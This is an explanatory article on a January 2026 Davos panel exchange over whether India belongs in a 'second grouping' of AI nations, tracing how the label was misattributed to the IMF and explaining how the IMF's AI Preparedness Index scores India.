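# The Davos dispute of January 2026 over India's rank in artificial intelligence

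## Who took part, and what was at stake?

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, panel moderator Ian Bremmer said India was "clearly in the second grouping" of countries in artificial intelligence (AI). Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, replied that India was "clearly in the first group". Indian newspapers reported the exchange as a quarrel with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was also on the panel and said before it ended that she had not put India in the second category.

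The groups were informal. Bremmer took them from a remark Georgieva had made a few minutes earlier, when she sorted countries by whether they make AI happen, watch it happen or wonder what is happening. No published IMF index contains such tiers. The label still mattered because of who was on the stage and what the Indian government had planned for the following month.

### The session and the people on stage

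The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva and founded in 1971. In 2015 the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organisation for public-private cooperation, according to its *Our Institutional Framework*. It passes no laws, and its panels make no decisions. It matters because of who attends. The Forum's *In pictures* (2026) puts attendance that year at close to 3,000 people from 130 countries, including 64 heads of state and government and nearly 830 chief executives and company chairs, so a minister who speaks there is speaking to possible investors.

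The session, "AI Power Play, No Referees", ran from 16:30 to 17:15. The World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026) described its subject as a race in which leading AI nations try to keep their dominance while others struggle to end their dependence on foreign technology. Such talk was common in Davos that day. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, and that the head of Google DeepMind said China's technology was only months behind America's.

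Most of what is known about the exchange comes from Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), a transcript on the website of a digital policy observatory. The transcript looks machine-made. For instance, it has Bremmer introducing Vaishnaw as minister for "economic electronics". But The Free Press Journal's *'India Clearly In First Group Of AI Powers'* also attributes the phrase at the centre of the dispute, "second grouping", to the moderator, not Georgieva.

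Bremmer is the president and founder of GZERO Media and of Eurasia Group, a consultancy that advises companies and investors on political risk. He holds no public office. He mentioned India's rank in passing while setting up a question. This was his judgement as a commentator and did not commit any institution.

Georgieva was there as managing director of the IMF. Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, sat beside her. Microsoft sells AI services around the world, and Smith said it was working with India on assurances that supply would continue. He spoke a good deal about diffusion, the spread of AI use through an economy rather than the invention of AI. He cited a Microsoft estimate that 25 per cent of people in the global north use generative AI, against 14 per cent in the global south, and said the gap was widening.

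The fourth speaker, Khalid Al-Falih, was Saudi Arabia's investment minister and had earlier been its energy minister and chairman of the state oil company Aramco. He lost the investment post on 12 February, three weeks after the panel, in a reshuffle that made him a minister of state, as The Financial Express' *Saudi Arabia appoints new investment minister to bolster Vision 2030 delivery* (2026) reported. Some of the Forum's pages therefore give him a title he did not yet hold at the time of the panel. Al-Falih, too, claimed a place in the top category for his country.

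*Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026) lists Vaishnaw as minister of electronics and information technology, of railways, and of information and broadcasting. The first post made him responsible for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme of subsidised computing, model building and training in AI, so when he defended India's rank he was also defending his own department's work. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years.

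### Why an IMF remark carries weight

Forty-four countries founded the IMF in 1944, in the aftermath of the Great Depression. Its members, now 191, supply most of its money through subscriptions, and it says it can lend them about $1 trillion. It also examines every member's economic and financial policies, which it calls surveillance. The IMF's *What We Do* likens this to a regular health check. The managing director heads the staff who carry out these checks and chairs the Executive Board that discusses the results. When she compares countries aloud, listeners can easily assume she is reporting an IMF finding.

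Investors respond to what the IMF publishes. The usual measure is the spread on a government's bonds, which is the extra interest lenders demand over the rate on a safe benchmark. In *Speaking to the Markets*, Sagna and Zerbo (2025) used a language model to score the tone of 607 IMF press releases about 40 countries from 2020 to 2024, and followed spreads for 30 days after each release. When the tone was one standard deviation more positive than usual, spreads were roughly 55 basis points (0.55 percentage points) lower in the short term. For favourable language about debt, the difference was about 220 basis points. Many of these releases came out of loan negotiations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the loans.

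Aguilar Pérez (2025), in *Gatekeepers of the Market?*, studied IMF surveillance separately from lending. The study covers 67 emerging economies from 2004 to 2023. It compares countries whose assessments the IMF had just published with similar countries for which it published none that month. Spreads fell after publication, and they fell further when the assessment was optimistic or when the country voted at the United Nations much as the IMF's main shareholders did.

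All of this concerns formal documents about debts, budgets and reserves. Neither study deals with AI or with a moderator's passing remarks, and there is no good reason to think the words "second grouping" could have changed India's borrowing costs. Any harm from the remark would have been to India's reputation. A company choosing where to put a data centre, or a government looking for a partner, might trust a ranking more if it seemed to come from the IMF than if it came from a consultant or from India itself.

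The Indian government had also recently had to defend itself over an IMF grade. In its annual assessment of November 2025, the IMF gave a "C" to the quality of India's national accounts, the statistics from which gross domestic product (GDP) is calculated. When the statistics office released new quarterly growth figures within days, a leader of the opposition Congress party called them ironic in view of the grade, according to The Free Press Journal's *Congress MP Jairam Ramesh Calls GDP Data Ironic* (2025). The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told parliament that the grade was due to an outdated base year for the data and that the same IMF report expected growth of 6.5 per cent, according to The Week's *IMF did not question GDP growth figures* (2025). Because of this episode, her colleague who shared a stage with the head of the IMF at Davos seven weeks later had some reason to contest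 a low mark at once, even though the IMF had not given it.

### What India had announced

India was about to host the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which the government's Press Information Bureau published on the day of the panel, presents the event as the first global AI summit in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The organisers expected more than 400 exhibitors and over 150,000 visitors. India was trying to draw foreign companies and ministers to the summit, so "second grouping" was an awkward description to leave unanswered four weeks before it opened.

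It also clashed with a claim the government had been making for a month. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reported that Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an online comparison of national AI activity, had ranked India third, behind the United States and China. On 19 December 2025, Vaishnaw told the upper house of parliament in a written statement that India was among the tool's top three countries. The government released the statement as the Press Information Bureau's *India leading the world in AI talent acquisition* (2025). Eleven days later, a heading in the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) called India the world's third most AI-competitive nation. At Davos, Vaishnaw cited the Stanford ranking in his first reply to Bremmer. His ministry then put his side of the exchange in the headline of Digital India's *India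 in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), where "bouquet" is his word for a group and ROI stands for return on investment.

### Four terms

The Stanford tool is a composite index, a single number made by rescaling many indicators and averaging them with chosen weights. According to Outlook Business, it uses 42 indicators in eight areas, including research, infrastructure and public opinion. The choice of weights can change the result even when nobody disputes the data. For example, a country that scores 80 for research and 40 for infrastructure averages 60 if the two count equally, but 50 if infrastructure counts three times as much.

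A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model. The equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, has two, a and b, and fitting the line to data means adjusting them until the line runs close to the points. Training a language model is the same kind of adjustment with billions of parameters. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and the models of "20 billion or 50 billion parameters" that Vaishnaw spoke of are small compared with the largest ones.

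A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor that developers use to train and run most AI models. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires many small calculations at the same time, and AI models require much the same kind of arithmetic. A model with more parameters needs more memory and more arithmetic, so it needs more GPUs or larger ones. GPUs are expensive, which is why governments count them. The IndiaAI Mission lets students, researchers and start-ups use a shared pool of 38,000 at a subsidised rate, which the Press Information Bureau gives as 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar.

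A frontier model is one of the most capable models in the world at a given time, such as the best systems of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026. The term refers to what a model can do, so a very large model may not qualify, and a frontier model can be well behind the best a year later.

### Readiness, activity and power

People who say that a country is "ahead in AI" may mean that it is ready to use the technology, that a lot of AI work goes on there, or that it can use AI to get what it wants from others, and a country can be ahead in one of these ways without being ahead in the rest.

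The IMF measures how ready economies are to adopt AI, whoever invented it. Its AI Preparedness Index, first published in 2024 with data as of 2023, scores them from 0 to 1. Georgieva told the panel that the IMF looks at physical infrastructure, workers' skills, diffusion, and regulation and ethics. She named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three. Denmark has good networks, an educated workforce and a capable state, but no company that builds frontier models. Georgieva called China's capabilities "very potent" but said its size keeps it from ranking that high.

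Activity is the amount of AI work in a country, including papers, start-ups, investment, hiring and new models. The Stanford tool mainly measures activity, and so do India's best figures. The Press Information Bureau reports that in 2024 India accounted for 19.9 per cent of AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that only one country contributed more. Such a figure reflects the number of Indian programmers but does not measure how well an average Indian firm or school could use AI. A large country can lead in activity while most of its people have little to do with it.

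Power over others is harder to measure, because it depends on how easily other countries could replace what one country supplies or might withhold. The Netherlands is small, but the Dutch company ASML, which Smith mentioned on the panel, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Vaishnaw asked whether the owner of a very large model could hurt India by switching it off, and he thought not. Pranjal Sharma, an Indian columnist in the audience, was less sure, and recalled an Indian company that had lost its digital services within seconds. Smith accepted that the danger was real and wanted governments to agree to keep such cut-offs out of trade disputes.

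On stage, the speakers moved between these meanings without saying so. Georgieva used her categories to describe readiness. Bremmer borrowed them but was asking about power, specifically how far a country like India could act independently of what the Americans and Chinese did. Vaishnaw answered him by listing what India was building and citing its place in the Stanford ranking, both of which are mostly evidence of activity.

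## Did the IMF place India in a second group?

The IMF did not place India in a second group. Georgieva described three categories of country to the panel but never said which one India belonged to. Bremmer put India in the second and told the audience that the grouping was hers. Some of her remarks, however, could fairly give the impression that India ranked below the leaders.

Most of this account comes from the Digital Watch transcript, which is not entirely reliable, but other accounts support the key wording. Storyboard18, drawing on the news site Moneycontrol, gives the same three groups and the same top three countries. The phrases "way, way behind" and "second grouping" also appear in Firstpost's *India ranks among top global AI powers, says Ashwini Vaishnaw at Davos* (2026). The World Economic Forum's live blog by Markovitz and colleagues matches the transcript on other remarks,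 such as Georgieva's "accordion of opportunities", but does not mention the dispute. None of these three reports Georgieva's denial on stage, which comes from the transcript. The Forum has put the audio of the whole session online.

### Georgieva's three categories

Bremmer opened by asking how AI was changing power around the world. Georgieva mentioned the IMF's index of AI readiness and sorted countries into those that "make it happen", those that "watch it happen" and those that ask "what the heck is happening". Then she said "on a serious note" and turned to the four things the index measures. The categories seem to have been a joke, or at least a light way into the subject, and they seem to have been her own rather than the IMF's. She said "I would put them" about the categories, but "we" when she described how the IMF created the index, chose what to look at and ranked countries.

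She then ranked the countries, putting "a very small group of countries" at the top. The United States, Denmark and Singapore came first in it, and she said China was too big to get that high. She then spoke of "many emerging market economies with comparative strength", and named Saudi Arabia and "actually" India among them, India because of its bet on information technology. She said these countries were "in the higher spectrum", while low-income countries and a large number of middle-income ones were "way, way behind".

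She did not say how this ranking related to her three categories. "In the higher spectrum" is not standard English, but it most likely means the upper part of the scale. That gives India only a rough position and does not show where one group ends and the next begins.

### Bremmer's version

When she had finished, Bremmer repeated the categories with a small change, from making AI happen to making AI. In his version, "you make it, you watch it being made", or you have no idea what is being made. A country can make AI happen by buying it, training people to use it and putting it to work in hospitals and offices, but it needs companies that build models or chips to make AI itself.

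Bremmer then put the United States and China in the first category. Georgieva's top three had been the United States, Denmark and Singapore, and she had just explained why China was not among them. Bremmer did not list the countries in the second group. He said there was "a lot of movement" in it and went straight on to worries about the transatlantic relationship, so he apparently had America's European allies in mind. Denmark is one of those allies, and the American president's designs on Greenland, a Danish territory, were widely discussed at Davos that week. Bremmer's second group therefore probably included Denmark, which Georgieva had placed among the top three in the world.

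He asked Smith two questions before turning to Vaishnaw. He praised India's talent and growth, called the country an AI player, and said it was "clearly in the second grouping that Kristalina's talking about". He said such a country had to think to some degree about aligning with the United States or China, and asked how far India could act independently.

Bremmer's question assumed that India was in a second group, and he attributed that placement to the head of the IMF, who was sitting beside him. She had spoken of categories and of the very small group at the top, but she had not used the word "grouping" or said anything about alignment. Much of the later confusion in the press goes back to Bremmer's sentence, because anyone who took him at his word would conclude that she had put India in the second group.

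### The replies on stage

Vaishnaw repeated Bremmer's word, saying that India was "clearly in the first group". He said India was making good progress in all five layers of AI, then pointed to the services and small models that Indian companies were putting to use. Turning to rankings, he said he did not know what the IMF's criteria had been. Georgieva had listed the four criteria a few minutes earlier, and one was diffusion, which he had just called India's focus. Storyboard18 noted that he was claiming a strength that the IMF's own framework counts. He cited Stanford's ranking and concluded, "I don't think your classification in the second bouquet is right."

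It is unclear whom Vaishnaw meant by "your". Bremmer had asked the question, and Vaishnaw had just said "the IMF criteria", when "your criteria" would have been more natural if he were addressing Georgieva, the head of the IMF. This weakly suggests that he meant Bremmer. But he would have had no reason to mention the IMF's criteria unless he believed that the IMF had placed India in the second group. He seems to have accepted Bremmer's account of what Georgieva had said, although he had heard her himself.

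Bremmer did not defend the placement. He asked Vaishnaw how AI would affect India's role in the world, and the conversation moved on to investment in Saudi Arabia. Georgieva spoke at length soon afterwards about jobs and productivity, but did not correct anyone.

Al-Falih brought the subject up again. Bremmer had suggested to him that Saudi Arabia was bringing AI into its economy almost from scratch. Al-Falih disagreed, saying that his country had developed a large language model in Arabic. He also said that AI had cut the time needed to diagnose diabetic eye disease by 80 per cent, and that one company had used it to cut the chemicals it needed to desalinate water by 30 per cent. Most of his examples were of AI in use, which fits Georgieva's wording better than Bremmer's. He then turned to her and said, "We're in your first category," although nobody had explicitly put Saudi Arabia in a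 different one.

Georgieva answered, "I have not declared either India or Saudi Arabia in the second category", and said she would accept Vaishnaw's claim. He thanked her. Bremmer joked that everyone would be in the first category from then on, and offered "participation prizes". Georgieva replied that she would not go that far.

She disowned the second category and, as a courtesy, let the two ministers' claims to a place in the first stand. She did not say that the IMF had placed either country in a first category, and she could not have, because the index gives each economy a score and has no categories.

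### What her words implied

Still, she had arguably put India in a lower group without saying so. She ranked countries in three steps: a very small group at the top, emerging markets with some strengths, and a large number of countries far behind. Less than a minute earlier, she had named three categories. If the categories correspond to the steps, India falls in the middle, among those who watch. Bremmer interpreted her this way almost at once. Vaishnaw seems not to have found it strange, and Al-Falih thought it necessary to claim the first category from her. She also let the placement stand through several more answers before she denied it.

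This reading gives odd results for other countries. If the first category consists of the countries at the very top of the index, then China may be in the second along with India, and it is hard to see why that would be an insult. If the first category consists of the countries that build the most powerful AI, then China is in it but Denmark is not, and a country's readiness score no longer determines its category. Bremmer grouped countries by the second test but claimed the authority of an index built for the first. Georgieva also attributed India's strength to its bet on information technology, and a country that made such a bet is a poor fit for "those who watch it happen".

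Her remarks do imply that India was less ready for AI than the top countries. She called India strong for an emerging market but put it below a small group of leaders, and she never took this back. Vaishnaw therefore had something of hers to dispute, but it was a much milder claim than the one he had been asked about, and it did not concern whether India would have to choose between Washington and Beijing.

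### How the press told it

Most Indian reports the next day attributed the label to Georgieva. The news agency ANI wrote that Vaishnaw had rejected her "suggestion" that India belonged to a second tier. Lokmat Times ran ANI's story as *At Davos, Ashwini Vaishnaw pushes back* (2026), with a note that it was published automatically and no editor had reviewed it. ThePrint ran the same opening. Another agency, UNI, also attributed the "second grouping" claim to Georgieva, as did Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) and Editorji's *India is a top AI power, not IMF's 'second grouping'* (2026). Newspapers print agency reports without having covered the event themselves, so an error in one report can reach many readers.

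Other outlets reported the facts correctly but still presented the exchange as a dispute with the IMF. The Free Press Journal attributed the second-group description to the moderator in its text, but its headline was about Vaishnaw countering the IMF. Firstpost summarised Georgieva's remarks accurately and wrote that "another panellist" had put India in the second grouping, but it still described the minister as rejecting an IMF ranking. Storyboard18 did not say who had placed India in the second group.

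NDTV, a large Indian broadcaster, published both versions. *India In First Group Of AI Powers* attributed the dispute to remarks by Georgieva. A later NDTV report (2026), which also covered her response, named Bremmer as the source and described the exchange as one between him and Vaishnaw. That report quoted Bremmer as calling India a "Tier 2 AI power", but nobody uses the word "tier" in the transcript of the exchange.

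The mistake also appears in Digital Watch's summary above the transcript. Digital Watch applied Georgieva's phrase "make it happen" to the United States and China, although that list was Bremmer's, and described India and Saudi Arabia as challenging the IMF's framework. The summary omits her denial, which appears in the transcript below.

Vaishnaw's reply changed as well. The closing sentence exists in at least five forms:

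| Source | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Digital Watch (transcript) | "I don't think your classification in the second bouquet is right." |
| Lokmat Times (from ANI) | "I don't think your classification in the second book is right." |
| Business Standard | "I don't think your classification of India in the second tier is correct." |
| NDTV | "I don't think your classification is correct." |
| Firstpost | "So I don't think your classification in the second bouquet is right." |

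Firstpost and the transcript agree word for word, so the table contains four different versions of the phrase. A fifth, "second tier", appears in an opinion piece for India TV by Sharma (2026). The match between Firstpost and the transcript is some reason to trust "bouquet", and Vaishnaw's own ministry used the word in its headline.

The shortest version of Vaishnaw's answer spread most widely. It appears in several NDTV reports and in a social media post of 21 January by Shashank Mattoo, which Firstpost embedded under a caption blaming the IMF chief. In this version, Vaishnaw says he does not know the IMF's criteria, says Stanford ranks India third for preparedness, and tells someone that "your classification" is wrong. In the fuller transcript, he claims third place for penetration, preparedness and talent, then corrects himself to say that India is second for talent. The short version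 also omits "the second bouquet" and his closing claim that India belonged in the first. Because it leaves out Bremmer's question and puts the classification so soon after the IMF's criteria, "your" can hardly mean anyone but the IMF.

Reports also differ on the day. Vaishnaw spoke on Tuesday, 20 January. UNI, Editorji and NDTV gave the correct day, but ANI, Business Standard and Firstpost wrote that he spoke on Wednesday. The late hour in India may explain the error. The World Economic Forum's *人工智能*, a Chinese-language listing of its AI sessions, gives the time as 17:30 to 18:15 Central European Time. Digital Watch gives 16:30 to 17:15, which is probably the same slot in universal time. The session began at 10 p.m. in India, and most newsrooms there published the story on Wednesday. UNI, Editorji and NDTV also wrote that Vaishnaw made the remarks "on the sidelines" of the Forum, although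 he made them on stage.

### What Georgieva said afterwards

In an interview with NDTV's Vishnu Som in Davos, Georgieva called the exchange a "small hiccup" and said, "The moderator was speculating" (*'It Was The Moderator'*, 2026). She said the IMF saw India as "one of the major forces in developing AI". NDTV gave two conflicting dates for the interview, Tuesday and the day after the panel (Wednesday 21 January). The second is more likely.

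"Speculating" fairly describes part of what Bremmer did, since he filled in categories that she had left empty. But he presented the result as hers, in her presence. Her new description of India also differed from what she had discussed on stage. The index measures readiness to adopt AI, but she was now praising India for developing it, which is closer to what Bremmer had meant by making AI. She gave no rank and did not say that India was in the first group.

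After the correction, the news agency IANS still reported that Vaishnaw had been answering remarks by Georgieva that put India in a "second grouping". The same story, *WEF 2026* (2026), published on 23 January, also reported her praise, including her view that India's prospects in AI were "remarkable".

Bremmer does not appear to have replied in public. The NDTV report that named him included no response from him. In *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026), which his company GZERO Media published on 24 January, he spoke about inequality and the danger of an AI crisis between the United States and China.

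Georgieva came closest to placing India in the first group in a speech at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026. In the speech, which the IMF published as *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), she said India was "on the forefront of making things happen". She also contrasted India's practical approach with that of countries pursuing the most complex language models, much as Vaishnaw had in Davos. She was speaking as a guest at an Indian government event, and the IMF had not published a new assessment of India's readiness.

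## How does the IMF index work, and where does it put India?

The IMF's published figure for India is a 2024 score of 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, in its AI Preparedness Index. That put India 72nd of 174 economies. Singapore, Denmark and the United States had the highest scores, between 0.77 and 0.80. The index does not measure GPUs, AI models or companies' use of AI, so most of what Vaishnaw listed in India's favour on stage could not have affected the score.

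### An index from a study of jobs

The index comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a paper about AI's effect on work. The paper estimated that almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, a figure Georgieva quoted at Davos, and used the index to assess which countries were best prepared for the change. The index therefore includes retraining and social protection as well as broadband. The paper is a staff discussion note, which the IMF publishes to invite comment and which does not necessarily represent its views.

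The index became more official on 25 June 2024, when the IMF put the scores on its website as an interactive dashboard. The dashboard covered 174 economies, up from 125 countries in the original paper. In *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, Melina (2024) presented the dashboard as a resource for working out which policies a country needs. The IMF's methodology note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, names the IMF itself as the compiler.

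The authors saw their focus on adoption rather than invention as an improvement on earlier indices because it lets the comparison include poor countries, which will mostly adopt technology that others invent. In *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, Mandon (2025) notes that China and the United States, the two countries in Bremmer's first category, dominate invention.

### From raw figures to a score

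The index has four dimensions. They cover a country's digital infrastructure, the skills of its workers and its labour market policies, its capacity for innovation and openness to trade, and its regulation and ethics. Each dimension contains several indicators. They come in different units, such as subscriptions per 100 people or tariffs in per cent, so the IMF first converts each one to a scale from 0 to 1. If x is a country's figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures of any country, the formula is:

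score = (x − min) / (max − min)

This is min-max normalisation. The lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the others fall in between. For indicators where a low figure is good, the scale has to run the other way. The IMF says, for example, that it constructs its indicator for the cost of internet access so that a higher value means cheaper access.

This example uses invented figures, starting with fixed telephone lines, one of the ten indicators of digital infrastructure. If the country with the fewest lines has none and the country with the most has 50 per 100 inhabitants, a country with 5 scores (5 − 0) / (50 − 0), or 0.10. If it averages 0.50 on the other nine indicators, its score for the dimension is (0.10 + 9 × 0.50) / 10, or 0.46. The IMF then averages the four dimensions. If the country scores 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60 on the other three, its final score is 0.59.

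If a country with 5 telephone lines per 100 people tripled that number to 15, its score for that indicator would rise from 0.10 to 0.30, but its final score would rise by only 0.005. If it stayed at 5 while the leading country went from 50 lines to 100, its indicator score would drop from 0.10 to 0.05. Scores in this index are relative to the best and worst performers in the sample, so one extreme figure can push most other countries towards the bottom of an indicator.

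### What goes into the score

The IMF lists 29 indicators from eight institutions. Six of the indicators come from surveys by the World Economic Forum, which hosted the Davos panel.

| Dimension | Indicators | Examples | Weight of one indicator in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, secure servers, postal reliability | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, digital skills, science graduates, retraining, wage flexibility | 2.3% |
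| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, papers and patents, bank credit, tariffs | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Adaptability of laws to digital business, quality of government | 12.5% |

The weights in the table come from the averaging and assume that each line of the IMF's list counts once. They vary widely because each dimension makes up a quarter of the index, no matter how many indicators it contains. For example, survey answers about how well a country's laws adapt to digital business count five times as much as the share of people who use the internet.

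Some of the indicators seem only distantly related to AI, but the IMF gives a reason for each. It treats fixed telephone lines as a sign of mature communications. It includes the postal service because reliable delivery takes advanced logistics and skilled workers, and tariffs because low ones make it easier to get foreign technology. These links are plausible, though some are loose. A country whose people went straight to mobile phones scores badly on telephone lines, even though it may not have needed them. The IMF also scores a country higher when individual firms set wages, but concedes that collective bargaining might do more to get workers retrained.

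None of the 29 indicators directly counts GPUs, AI models or firms that use AI. The closest is "frontier technology readiness", a United Nations measure of scientific papers and patents that makes up about 4 per cent of the index. Doubling India's pool of subsidised GPUs would not change its score. India's training programmes might raise the score a little through the digital skills indicator.

The published index also leaves out diffusion, although Georgieva named it as one of the four things the IMF looks at, according to the Digital Watch transcript. In its place is innovation and economic integration, a dimension that covers research spending, papers and patents, bank credit, trade barriers, and the freedom of capital and people to cross borders.

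Her choice of word probably reflects the indicators, which Cazzaniga and colleagues picked based on research into why technology spreads faster in some countries than in others. But firms in a country with conditions that help technology spread, such as low tariffs and plenty of credit, may still make little use of AI. A few indicators do measure how many people use a technology, but they cover older technologies such as the internet and mobile payments. Success at diffusion, which Vaishnaw called India's focus, would therefore have raised the country's score only indirectly, if at all.

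### India's result

Civil Services Chronicle's *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness Index (AIPI) 2024* gives scores of 0.800 for Singapore, 0.778 for Denmark, 0.771 for the United States and 0.492 for India. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* puts China 31st with 0.63, Sri Lanka 92nd with 0.43 and Bangladesh 113th with 0.38. Other reports give China 0.64, a difference probably due to rounding.

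IndiaAI is the Indian government's AI portal. Its article on the index also names the areas the IMF assesses, so the criteria Vaishnaw said he did not know were available on a government website.

The scores by dimension need some care. Deccan Chronicle's *India scores lower than some Asian peers in AI preparedness* printed these figures:

| Economy | Digital infrastructure | Human capital and labour | Innovation and integration | Regulation and ethics | Overall score |
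|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Indonesia | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| United States | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Singapore | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

Mandon explains that each dimension contributes up to 0.25 to the total, so India's 0.11 for digital infrastructure is out of 0.25, not 1. India's figures are consistent with this, since the four add up to its overall score of 0.49, while their average is only 0.12. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, India's scores are about 0.44 for digital infrastructure, 0.48 for human capital, 0.44 for innovation and 0.60 for regulation. These are approximate because multiplying by four also multiplies the rounding error. Rounding also explains why the rows for Singapore, the United States and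 the United Kingdom do not add up exactly.

India trailed China by 0.15, and more than half of that gap came from digital infrastructure. The two countries were level on regulation and ethics, India's best dimension. That dimension includes "voice and accountability", roughly how freely citizens can choose and criticise their government, which probably lowered China's score. India's gap with the United States was spread almost evenly across the four dimensions, so no single reform would close it.

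Georgieva was generous in placing India "in the higher spectrum". *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. India scored slightly above the emerging-market average and well below the advanced-economy average. Its rank puts it in the top half of the world but not the top third.

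The rank is also less stable than the score, because many countries have scores close to India's. *Los países de Latinoamérica y el Caribe que están mejor preparados* (2026), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, cites the index's figures for Latin America and the Caribbean from a World Bank report of October 2026. Peru and Colombia had 0.49, the same as India, and Brazil, Panama and Barbados had 0.50. With five countries in that region alone within about a hundredth of India's score, a small change in one indicator could move India several places.

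### A scale without tiers

The IMF sorts countries in two ways, but neither produces the groups that the panel argued about. The dashboard divides the scale into five brackets, according to Starkville Daily News' *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness*. The IMF also labels each country as an advanced economy, an emerging market economy or a low-income country.

Those three labels are the closest thing in the index to Georgieva's three categories, and her spoken ranking roughly followed them. India is in the middle one. But the labels describe a country's general level of economic development, and the IMF economists use them to compare averages. They do not depend on a country's AI score, and China is an emerging market too. The method uses the word "second" for areas of policy, not for countries. The economists call innovation and regulation "second-generation" preparedness because these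 become fully effective once a country has infrastructure and skills.

The scores also show no obvious gap between a top group and the rest. Starkville Daily News gives scores of 0.77 for the Netherlands and the United States, and 0.76 for Finland and Estonia. *Responsible AI Readiness Index* (Guite, 2024), a presentation to an IMF statistics forum, includes a chart of the ten best-prepared economies, in which the tenth scores about 0.75. The "very small group" that Georgieva put at the top is the first few countries on a list where scores fall in small steps.

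### Is the 2024 result still current?

Georgieva listed the top three in a different order from the 2024 scores, which put Singapore first and the United States third. A newer edition could explain the difference, but the IMF does not seem to have published one.

The IMF has made two corrections. In March 2024 an editor's note to *Gen-AI* (2024) changed one indicator's name from "overall governance" to "government effectiveness". On 23 December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because it had less than a quarter of the data for at least one dimension of each. The nine were Afghanistan, Macao, the Maldives, Puerto Rico, São Tomé and Príncipe, Somalia, South Sudan, Taiwan and Uzbekistan. None was in the top three, and the IMF reported no change to any other country's score.

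The withdrawal affects India's rank slightly. DP Tribune's *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness* shows that Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan had all scored 0.20 or less, far below India. Any of the other six may have scored above it. If all nine were among the original 174, India would now rank between 66th and 72nd of 165. The familiar "72nd of 174" dates from the June 2024 launch.

Later users of the index have kept using the same data. A World Bank blog post on Mandon's paper uses the index with data as of 2023. In the Latin American figures of October 2026, Venezuela scores 0.27, the same as in 2024. Georgieva most likely named the right three countries without meaning to rank them. Denmark and the United States were only 0.007 apart.

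Some of the data labeled "as of 2023" is older than that, because the IMF uses the latest year available for each indicator. For five of the six World Economic Forum surveys, the links in the IMF's note open charts covering 2017 to 2019, so some of the survey responses in the index probably predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022.

### How much weight the score can bear

The IMF recommends using the index scores to find areas where a country could improve, not "for ranking purposes", though nearly everyone has used them to rank countries. It advises against ranking because several indicators record people's opinions. By the IMF's labels, ten of the 29 indicators are surveys of perceptions. They include all the indicators for regulation and ethics, so they make up roughly 45 per cent of the index.

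Georgieva has not followed this advice. At Davos she said, "And then we rank countries." In a World Economic Forum podcast from the previous year's meeting, she had said the index "ranks countries". Bremmer and Vaishnaw understandably treated it as a ranking.

The IMF also acknowledges in the note that there is "no internationally accepted statistical standard" for such an index. A statistician can check whether a government has calculated its GDP correctly because countries have agreed on rules for national accounts, but no such rules exist for an AI preparedness score. Another team could choose different indicators and rank countries differently, and its ranking would be just as defensible. The IMF adds that its selection probably misses some relevant factors, since nobody yet knows what institutions an economy needs to use AI widely.

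Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledged that their simple averages could understate what matters most, because the weights are equal, and could be distorted by extreme values. To check this, they recalculated the index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. They found one such combination for each of the four dimensions, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and added them up. The results were "indistinguishable" from those of simple averaging.

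This is good evidence that the weights within each dimension matter little, probably because countries with good broadband also tend to have secure servers and cheap internet access. But the check used the same indicators and again weighted the four dimensions equally, so it cannot show whether the indicators were the right ones or whether regulation should count as much as infrastructure.

The authors also found that each dimension was related to the share of workers in information and communications across 142 countries. In low-income countries the link was strong for infrastructure and skills, while in advanced economies it was stronger for regulation and innovation. This partly supports the choice of dimensions, but the comparison uses employment in the whole computing and telecommunications sector, which doesn't measure the use of AI.

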